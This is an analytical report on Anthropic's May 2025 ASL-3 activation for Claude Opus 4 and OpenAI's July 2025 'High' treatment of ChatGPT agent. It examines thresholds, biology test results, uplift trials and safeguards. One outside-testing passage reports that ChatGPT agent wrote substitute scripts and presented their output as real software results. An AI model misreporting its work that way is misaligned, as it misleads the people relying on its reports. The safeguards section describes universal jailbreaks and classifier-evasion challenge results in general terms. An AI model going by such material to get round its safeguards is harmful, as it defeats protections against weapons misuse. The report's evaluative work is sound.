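# Public declarations that AI models reached risk thresholds: what Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 announcements told the world

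## What does it mean to declare that a model has crossed a risk threshold?

In May 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). On 17 July 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability. Each company feared that its model might help someone with modest scientific training make a biological weapon, but admitted that it did not know whether the model could.

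Both announcements followed from policies that the companies had already published, known as frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a developer's written plan for handling catastrophic risks from its most capable models. In it, the developer promises to put stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, called a risk threshold. A declaration is a public statement that a model is on one side of that threshold, or is being treated as if it were. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI safety nonprofit METR, companies began publishing such frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one.

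### How the two frameworks worked in 2025

Opus 4 came out under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025. (Anthropic (2026) replaced it with a "comprehensive rewrite" in February.) Under the 2025 policy, staff first check whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one that was fully tested. A model qualifies if there has been a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with better algorithms, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. If it qualifies, staff map the ways an attacker could use it, test a version without safety training, try hard to draw out its best performance, and forecast how much better it might do by the next round of testing.

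All of this goes into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to see that the company follows the policy, read the report and make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination". If they decide to release the model, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, before going ahead.

Anthropic's staff have to show that a model is far enough below the threshold. If they cannot, the company will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so the protections can go up without proof that the model is dangerous. In a footnote, Anthropic more or less foresaw the position it reached in May 2025. It said there might be "a substantial period" when models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot exclude the risk to its satisfaction.

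OpenAI makes this kind of decision somewhat differently. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations". For each one, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. More intensive "deep dives", such as expert probing or laboratory studies, can follow. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The panel considers the scores but is not bound by them, since the framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, and can make it without the panel. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board may reverse it.

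OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's "act as though" rule. The closest it comes is OpenAI's promise to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. So on a plain reading, OpenAI did more than its framework required when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without having decided that it was.

The public learned of these decisions because both companies had also promised to publish information about their assessments. Anthropic promised to release summaries of its capability and safeguards reports with each deployed model, and OpenAI promised to release its test results and its reasoning for each major deployment.

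### Where the lines lie

Anthropic's threshold is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist" people with only basic training in science or engineering to obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

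A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly the same person in mind, such as someone with a science degree and no experience with weapons.

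Neither company's threshold is a number, and the wording of both is open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that it is unclear whether a High model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's policy words its threshold in two ways. The main table (help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons) differs from the appendix (help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them). A model that helped with only one of those steps would meet the appendix wording but arguably not the table's. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of capabilities that would trigger stronger protections, but it treats the list as sensitive, so the public cannot check a model against it.

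Frameworks across the industry are similarly vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but their stronger complaint is that commitments this vague make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

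### Four statements that are easy to confuse

Once the tests are in, a developer can make any of these statements about a model:

- It is below the threshold.
- We cannot rule out that it is above.
- We are treating it as if it were above.
- We have shown that it is above.

A developer that says a model is below a risk threshold, or has been shown to be above it, is making a claim about the model. A developer that says it cannot rule out that the model is above the threshold is making a claim about the evidence, which can be true even if the model is harmless. A developer that says it is treating the model as if it were above the threshold is describing its own conduct.

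Anthropic made separate statements about two models on the same day. Its *System Card* (2025), which reports the tests and safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, placed Sonnet 4 below the threshold. For Opus 4, the company wrote that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and was therefore applying the stronger protections as a "precautionary, provisional action". OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Both statements can be called precautionary declarations, because each company acted on the possibility that its model had crossed the threshold, without claiming to have shown that it had.

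Under Anthropic's policy, if the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it automatically treats the model as if it had. But stronger safeguards do not by themselves show that a company could not rule this out, because it is free to add safeguards it does not think it needs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready early and start finding faults in them. Their use is therefore weaker evidence about Opus 4 than Anthropic's accompanying admission that its tests could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

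OpenAI's wording has a similar problem. Lacking definitive evidence that a model is above the threshold is not quite the same as being unable to rule it out, because that evidence would also be lacking for a model clearly below the threshold. The doubt comes from another remark in the system card, that OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that small improvements since then could add up to crossing the threshold.

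### Why "cannot rule it out" can last a long time

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in evaluations, and most are rule-out. A rule-out test uses a task that a model past the threshold should be able to do. If the model fails despite the testers' real effort to get its best work, they can conclude that it is below the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, because a model may answer textbook questions about growing viruses and still be of little use to a beginner whose cultures keep dying.

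A rule-in test has to demonstrate the dangerous ability itself, consistently and to a higher standard. Because the thresholds concern the help a model gives people, the test is typically a trial in which one group of people works with the model and another works without it. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift.

Anthropic set two thresholds for one set of virology tasks. A score under 50% ruled the capability out, a score over 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored over 80% on one of these tasks, but that was not enough to determine whether it had the capability.

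Human trials take a lot of work. For Anthropic's, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, and specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one indicator in a comparison of seven AI companies, Anthropic was the only company with such a trial. These trials measure only planning on paper, and testing whether a novice could carry out the plan in a laboratory takes longer. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants. The pilot found no uplift, but the people who had only the internet also did surprisingly well on the fairly basic procedures, so it was not strong evidence either way. As of September 2025, months after the release of Opus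 4, a larger laboratory study that Anthropic was co-sponsoring had not reported results.

Release schedules make the problem worse. OpenAI cited its faster pace of deployment as a reason to rely on automated tests, with periodic deeper checks. The evidence that could show a model has crossed a threshold is therefore the least likely to exist on launch day. Anthropic said that as models approach a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status".

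A finding that a model is below a threshold is not final either, because it reflects only what testers could get the model to do. OpenAI regards any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since users may later find better prompts or tools.

### ASL-3 and "High" are different kinds of label

Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's High mean different things. ASL-3 names a set of protections. In May 2025 these included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and security controls to stop non-state attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic had also used the term for models until October 2024, when it narrowed the meaning to safeguards. Under Anthropic's definition, a model needs the ASL-3 Standard when it "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", ASL-2 being the company's baseline. A model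 can therefore run under ASL-3 without ever being able to help anyone build a weapon.

The ASL-3 label does not identify the danger, either. Anthropic also requires the security half of ASL-3 at a different threshold, when a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Readers have to consult the accompanying documents to learn that the concern with Opus 4 was weapons.

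OpenAI's term "High", by contrast, describes a capability. A developer can apply ASL-3 protections to any model and truthfully say so, but a model is High only if it can give the help that the threshold describes. That is why OpenAI needed the words "treat as", and why Anthropic could add that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic does not always keep to this distinction. Its system card refers to "ASL-3 capabilities", so the confusion is understandable.

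### How much a yes-or-no message can carry

If a teacher reports only that a student passed an exam with a pass mark of 50, the student may have scored 51 or 98. An announcement about a risk threshold is a similarly coarse signal, because it sorts many possible states into a few categories and hides the differences within each. "Below the threshold" covers both a model that falls just short and one that has little ability in biology. "Treated as if above" covers a still wider range, from models that are below the threshold but hard to show to be below it, to models far above it.

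A coarse signal can still be informative, and the likelihood ratio measures how informative it is. The ratio is the probability of a declaration if the model has crossed the threshold, divided by its probability if the model has not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would issue a declaration for 90 of every 100 models that had crossed and 30 of every 100 that had not. The ratio is then 3. A reader who had given the model a one-in-five chance of having crossed, or odds of 1 to 4, would multiply those odds by 3 to get 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. That is more than double the reader's earlier estimate, but the model is still more likely than not to be below the threshold. If the developer were equally likely to issue the declaration in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and the reader's estimate should not change.

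## What did Anthropic announce in May 2025, and on what evidence?

Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Claude Opus 4, to be "sufficiently far away" from the CBRN-3 threshold and released it under the baseline protections, ASL-2. But the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* also said there was a "substantial probability" that Anthropic's next model might need ASL-3.

### From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4

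The decision about Sonnet 3.7 was difficult. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests each model and writes up the results, and its Alignment Stress Testing team critiques the write-up. The two teams repeated this process several times for Sonnet 3.7 because the first results were puzzling. The model scored 69.7% on one virology task, which was inconclusive because it fell between the company's 50% and 80% cutoffs. Anthropic gave more weight to its human trials, in which no participant, with or without the model, had produced a convincing plan free of critical mistakes.

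While Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were in training, Anthropic's staff tested several versions of each, including some without safety training. Some versions did better in biology and others in hacking or autonomous work, so the staff gave the executives the best score any version achieved on each test. This approach is cautious because the combined scores may overstate what any single version could do.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic provisionally released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's own policy also required it to check whether Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4, and it announced that the model did not.

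Before the launch, Anthropic had already decided to use ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model. Its policy would have required them anyway once the company could not rule out the danger, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the test results changed the decision.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when in doubt about whether the model could help "a novice terrorist".

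Kaplan's remark about modelling goes further than anything in the system card. It may refer to the "probabilistic model" that Anthropic uses to estimate what a test result means in the real world. Anthropic mentions this model in the card but gives none of its outputs.

### The planning trial

The threshold is about helping people, so the most directly relevant evidence came from the trial in which small groups planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and let them use any software they liked, but gave them no hints about how to use it.

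Deloitte's graders gave the control group an average of 25%, compared with 42% for people using Sonnet 4 and 63% for people using Opus 4. Dividing these averages by the control group's gives an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant had critical failures, though Anthropic later added that people using the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer than the control group.

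Anthropic had two thresholds for these results. An uplift of 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift in the trial was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

That seems reasonable given how noisy the numbers are. Anthropic reported margins of 13 points either way on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. Opus 4's uplift would have been almost 2.9 times if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, and exactly 2.8 times if the people using Opus 4 had averaged 70%.

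Grading could also change the result. Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of about 2.1 times in its system card, but the figure fell to 1.53, a drop of more than a quarter, when Deloitte updated its rubric. Opus 4 was only about a tenth below the threshold.

Sonnet 4 was much further from 2.8 times, since its users would have needed 28 more points to reach it. But Anthropic had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released, so the released model's gap may have been smaller.

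Anthropic may also have been stricter than it needed to be. It had worked out the two lines for a "real-world" trial, where people would also have to get hold of materials, work with their hands and keep going when things went wrong. A written plan tests none of that, so an uplift of 2.8 times on paper is presumably worth less in practice. Anthropic knew this and used similar lines anyway, to be conservative. It then declined to clear a model whose uplift was below the lower line.

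### A line that no model could reach

The upper threshold, an uplift of 5 times for significant risk, may have been impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed this out and noted that Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, as it would be for an ordinary percentage, the largest possible uplift was 4 times.

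This probably happened because Anthropic took a threshold meant for real-world risk and applied it to test scores. An untrained person's real-world chance of making a biological weapon is presumably tiny, so it could increase fivefold, but a test score of 25% can't because the maximum is 100%.

Anthropic did give an alternative to the fivefold line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, but did not define it alongside the results. There are at least three things it could mean:

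| Possible meaning of "raw uplift" | Opus 4 | Highest possible with a 25% control score |
|---|---|---|
| The gain over the control group, divided by the model group's score | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The gain over the control group in points | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| The model group's average score | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Ho and Berg suggested the first meaning, although they found it less natural than the second. It is equivalent to the fivefold threshold, and equally unreachable, because when someone scores five times as much as the control group, the gain makes up four-fifths of their score. The second meaning also sets an unreachable threshold, since a group starting at 25% can gain at most 75 points.

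The third is the only one that a model could satisfy, and the earlier system card gives it some support. For the Sonnet 3.7 trials, Anthropic decided in advance that an average score of 80% among people using the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. It interpreted a score below 50% as suggesting that several key steps were wrong. If "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" is a relabelled version of the 80% rule, the results are much easier to understand. Opus 4's 63% is between the two marks, and Sonnet 4's 42% is below both.

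Even so, this rule would not have cleanly separated the models. Under the older marking, people using Sonnet 3.7 averaged 50% in one group and 57% in another, and Anthropic still placed that model below the threshold.

### What the model could do on its own

Anthropic ran other tests on the models without human participants. It set each one a line in advance, and these are the results that it published for the threshold:

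| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Multiple-choice virology | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge | At least expert level on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Getting past a biosecurity check | Full success in at least one case | Not reached | Not reached |
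| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Close to human level | Human level on three |

Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one virology task and between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on the other. Sonnet 4 scored between the two thresholds on both tasks. Anthropic wrote that it believed Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but only a score below the 50% rule-out threshold would have helped to justify keeping the model at ASL-2. Elsewhere, Anthropic claimed that Sonnet 4 "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with its score of 0.635. The case for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 therefore had to come from the planning trial and the expert testers.

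The 0.83 is also hard to interpret because it is the best of five attempts, which Anthropic labels "max of 5". An attacker without training might not know which attempt was the good one. Anthropic made this point about a different biology test, where Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 if graders took its best answer out of 30, and there the company preferred the average. Taking the best attempt makes sense when the aim is to rule a capability out, but it is a generous measure when the aim is to show that the model has it.

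The multiple-choice test comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A model gets a question right only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic called the test saturated because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. The test still had some use as a measure of progress, but it could no longer help Anthropic rule out that a model had reached the threshold, because even a model that the company had placed below the threshold could beat the experts.

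On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic now gave Sonnet 3.7 a score of 18, but had reported 17 in that model's own system card. Human experts grade the answers, and Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable.

### What the experts thought

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models to see how much they would help someone developing a weapon. Anthropic set no pass mark for this part and asked the experts to report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

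The results for Sonnet 3.7 had suggested that it would not. With Opus 4, the experts noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but they still saw critical errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not by enough to matter. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before, and the company listed this among its reasons in its report on the activation.

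### Ruling out the next level

Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. The ASL-4 threshold is far higher, because a model has to give substantial help to a state weapons programme with expert teams and moderate resources. But the tests behind this conclusion were not obviously better.

Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of questions about unusual, harmless biological engineering, and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41. Nobody had measured how well people do on these questions, and Anthropic did not know what score should count as a pass. It treated the similar results as weak evidence that little had changed. It also warned that comparing each model only with the last could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which models cross a threshold unnoticed through a series of small steps.

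In a second group of tests, on computational biology, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six tasks. On some tasks, a model could score well by finding the answer in published papers, which made the results harder to interpret. One expert also spent two days trying to use the models to design new biological threats. Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place, but the expert considered it about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible mainly because the threshold is so high.

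### Why the label was a judgement

No single test result triggered the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4. Anthropic published seven scored tests for the threshold, including the planning trial, and Opus 4 clearly passed the mark on two. Sonnet 3.7 had also passed one of those two, the multiple-choice test. Anthropic described Opus 4's performance on dangerous weapons knowledge as "mixed".

Anthropic also did not publish a rule for combining the tests. Opus 4 would have stayed at ASL-2 under a rule that required most tests to come out positive before a model moved up. Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 3.7 before it, would have moved up to ASL-3 if a model had to score below the rule-out line on every test to stay at ASL-2. The company instead judged all the evidence together, and it seems to have given the most weight to differences between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in the planning trial, the first virology task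 and the experts' impressions.

The decision was still not arbitrary, because Opus 4 was ahead on almost every measure that separated the two models, often by a lot. But Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in a test translates to the real world, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge. More precise scores would not have answered either question. Ho and Berg, who criticized how little the tests could show, still considered the activation largely justified because the risk was plausible and nobody could rule it out.

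### The safeguards

The classifiers, the main protection against misuse, check both users' requests and the model's answers. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of conversations it wanted to forbid or allow. It expected them to increase computing costs moderately.

After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic believed that an attacker without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so the classifiers do not target single facts that anyone can look up. To get those answers, the attacker would probably need a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards across a whole subject. Anthropic therefore offered rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, hired outside firms to watch forums and black markets for them, and ran slower, more thorough checks on conversations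 afterwards. Vetted customers with a legitimate need could get exemptions. By the launch, according to Perrigo, the reward programme had led to the discovery of one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic patched. The person who found it received $25,000.

Anthropic did not expect these defences to be perfect. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and they needed an average of 50 hours. But the challenge used earlier classifiers trained on chemical weapons, and Anthropic deployed smaller ones. The company estimated that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

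Whether this is good enough depends on how one reads Anthropic's policy, which calls for protections that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took the phrase to mean that it had to find the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It conceded that the policy could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against unlikely routes too, or to stop every attempt to use the likely ones.

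The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who stole them could run Opus 4 without the classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, under a standard it had revised eight days before the launch. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data are meant to make copying them slow and easy to notice. Anthropic did not design these controls to stop a government that specifically targeted it.

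### What Anthropic kept back

Although the threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, almost all the public evidence concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration helped assess nuclear and radiological risks, but it shared only high-level findings with Anthropic, and the results are not public.

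Anthropic withheld some of its biology thresholds and results as too sensitive, though it gave the full assessment to its outside testing partners. It withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about so as not to encourage anyone to try them. The public version of its safeguards report also leaves out proprietary information and unfinished analysis.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a full marking scheme for a plan to acquire a biological weapon would partly serve as a guide to making one. But Ho and Berg doubted that safety could explain all of the gaps. They cited the undisclosed range of possible scores in the planning trial, which would have been no use to an attacker but would have let readers see whether a model could ever reach the fivefold line.

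## What did OpenAI announce in July 2025, and on what evidence?

OpenAI had been warning for five months that one of its models would soon reach High. It first did so in February 2025, in the *Deep research system card*, which covers a tool that searches the web at length and writes reports. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to gain this ability in the near future. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* repeated the passage almost word for word in April. The Safety Advisory Group had reviewed o3, a reasoning model, and judged it below High.

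On 18 June, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology, while o3 remained below it. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He was more worried about amateurs copying threats that experts already understand than about entirely new ones.

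OpenAI admitted in its June post that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. But it did not want to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be, and it had already applied early versions to o3. Like Anthropic before Opus 4, OpenAI had started work on the protections before it had a model it thought might need them.

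### What OpenAI said on 17 July

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier tool that uses websites by clicking and typing. Paying subscribers got it first. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), gave the news about biology after the benchmark scores and the instructions for use. OpenAI said in the post that it was "exercising caution", and in the system card it called this a "precautionary approach". It admitted in both that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold.

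The Safety Advisory Group had recommended treating the release as High. That is not one of the three outcomes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists for the group. OpenAI introduces the list with "These can include", so the group broke no rule, but the framework does not indicate how much evidence "treat as High" requires.

Two employees explained the decision on social media, both more bluntly than the system card. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called ChatGPT agent the first model OpenAI had classified as High. Barak said the view that models only repeat what a search engine would find "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). Barak called the risk "very real" and said that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible",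 but conceded that OpenAI could not say for sure that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm.

Barak argued that biology is a particular worry because materials are less of an obstacle to a biological weapon than to a nuclear or radiological one, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. Without safeguards, Barak said, ChatGPT agent could narrow the knowledge gap and give advice closer to a subject-matter expert's. Barak made no such claim about laboratory skills, and the experts OpenAI consulted thought that novices would still need them.

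Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the threshold more loosely than the framework does. In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *GPT Agent is standing by*, Gu wrote that OpenAI classifies a model as High if it "could significantly lower barriers to bio misuse—even if risk isn't certain". The framework requires that the model "can provide" meaningful assistance. By Gu's definition, ChatGPT agent is High rather than merely treated as High, but OpenAI had not established that it met the framework's definition. The threads therefore gave readers a stronger claim about the model than the system card did.

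Gu also called the launch a "pivotal moment" for the team, whose job until then had been to analyse capabilities and plan safeguards. Now OpenAI could not release a model like this one without the safeguards running.

### Small steps that add up

OpenAI justified the label by arguing that its models were already on the cusp of the threshold, and that gains which look minor individually could together take a model over it. This argument does not depend on any one test.

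The argument works because OpenAI's 2021 baseline is fixed, so every gain since then counts towards the total, whereas a comparison with the previous model counts only the latest gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests cannot detect a gain of less than five points and that each new model gains three. No model will look clearly more dangerous than the one before it, yet after four releases the total gain is twelve points. Anthropic had warned about this "frog-boiling effect" two months earlier.

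When a test has a pass mark, anyone who knows the mark and the model's score can check the decision. OpenAI's framework calls for such marks, but in the system card the company compared the model's biology scores with those of human experts and did not give a pass mark. The cumulative argument is much harder for outsiders to check, because it rests on a judgement about how close the earlier models already were to the threshold.

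The argument also applies to other releases. OpenAI could have made much the same argument about o3 in April, two months after it first described its models as on the cusp. A company that accepts the argument once will also find it hard to exempt later models of similar ability. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", in the words of its *GPT-5 system card*. The argument is a good reason for caution, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT agent in particular had crossed the threshold.

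### OpenAI's own tests

On OpenAI's own biology tests, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3, a conclusion that *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, also reached. The company mostly tested "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it trains to answer even dangerous requests. OpenAI reported these results:

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent | Compared with earlier models |
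|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | None given | Above 20% in all five categories | o3 with browsing was also above 20% |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Average of 40% | Above the average | No higher |
| 108 open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, consensus of experts 54% | Below the median | Highest score |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus of experts 80% | Between the two | All tested models fell in the same range |

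The virology questions came from SecureBio, which also supplied Anthropic's multiple-choice test. They had the same weakness as that test, since every model beat the human average, including the older GPT-4o. The human average OpenAI reported is much higher than the one Anthropic quoted, probably because OpenAI's version requires picking only one correct option per question.

The protocol questions describe a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and the model has to explain how to fix it. The human scores came from 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model in the comparison but below the median scientist. In April, OpenAI had reported that o3 with browsing beat the median with a score of 43%, yet it placed o3 below High and treated ChatGPT agent as High. It later lowered o3's score after doing more to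 remove contamination, which happens when a model can look up an answer instead of working it out.

The tacit-knowledge test covers know-how that people usually pick up from colleagues or by working in a lab. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific never published the questions, so a browsing model cannot find the answers online. On this test too, o3 had already passed the 63% mark in April. A reader could not tell from these four tests which of OpenAI's two models got the label.

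### What the outside testers found

The best evidence of a real difference comes from SecureBio. Eight of its staff tried the helpful-only ChatGPT agent by hand and found it roughly as good as o3, except that it was better at tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources. They thought this ability would be particularly useful to someone who meant harm.

To look for improvement, they chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 had answered correctly in no more than three of ten attempts. They then tried ten questions that depend mainly on searching the literature, taken from World-Class Biology, a test of expertise that few scientists have. ChatGPT agent got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

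That is a large difference on a very small sample. If o3 had a 15% chance of getting each question right, it would score four or more by luck about one time in twenty. Choosing questions that o3 fails also biases the comparison against o3, because another model of equal ability but different strengths would tend to do better on them. The virology questions are a partial check on this bias, since SecureBio selected them in a similar way and ChatGPT agent showed no gain on them.

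SecureBio also gave ChatGPT agent ten questions from each of two unpublished tests, one on dangerous human pathogens and one on general molecular biology. But the product seems to have changed during the testing. ChatGPT agent began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and it scored lower than o3.

Results on longer tasks were mixed. ChatGPT agent was nearly perfect at one computer-based design task and partly succeeded at a test of bypassing a biosecurity control, avoiding an error that had tended to stop earlier models. On another task it could not run the software it needed, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the software's results. Two virologists who questioned the model for about ten hours found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and could handle several linked requests at once. In SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Mueller and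 Donoughe (2026) still considered it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk.

OpenAI separately invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours with the model. On average, they rated its success at the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It did about as well as a subject-matter expert when it only had to supply information, but worse when it had to act, possibly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches.

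The 7.7 is a rating of the model's work, and the experts were much less sure how far a novice would get with it. They expected the biggest benefits to go to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology, who is close to the "novice" that OpenAI's threshold describes, would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could lead even semi-experienced people to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful novice willing to persist.

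OpenAI reported no trial comparable to Anthropic's planning trial. In June it had said it was investing in laboratory studies of novices working on harmless stand-in tasks, but the July system card contains no results from such studies.

### The thresholds that OpenAI said the model had not reached

OpenAI's next level above High is Critical. A model reaches it in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and carry out the whole process of making one without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has developed adequate safeguards, so declaring a model Critical would have far greater consequences for OpenAI than declaring it High.

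Experts from Signature Science, a national security and life sciences company, tested whether ChatGPT agent could help design new threats. They rated none of its attempts Critical. The model was good at pulling together published research, but the experts found no significant help beyond what existing resources offered.

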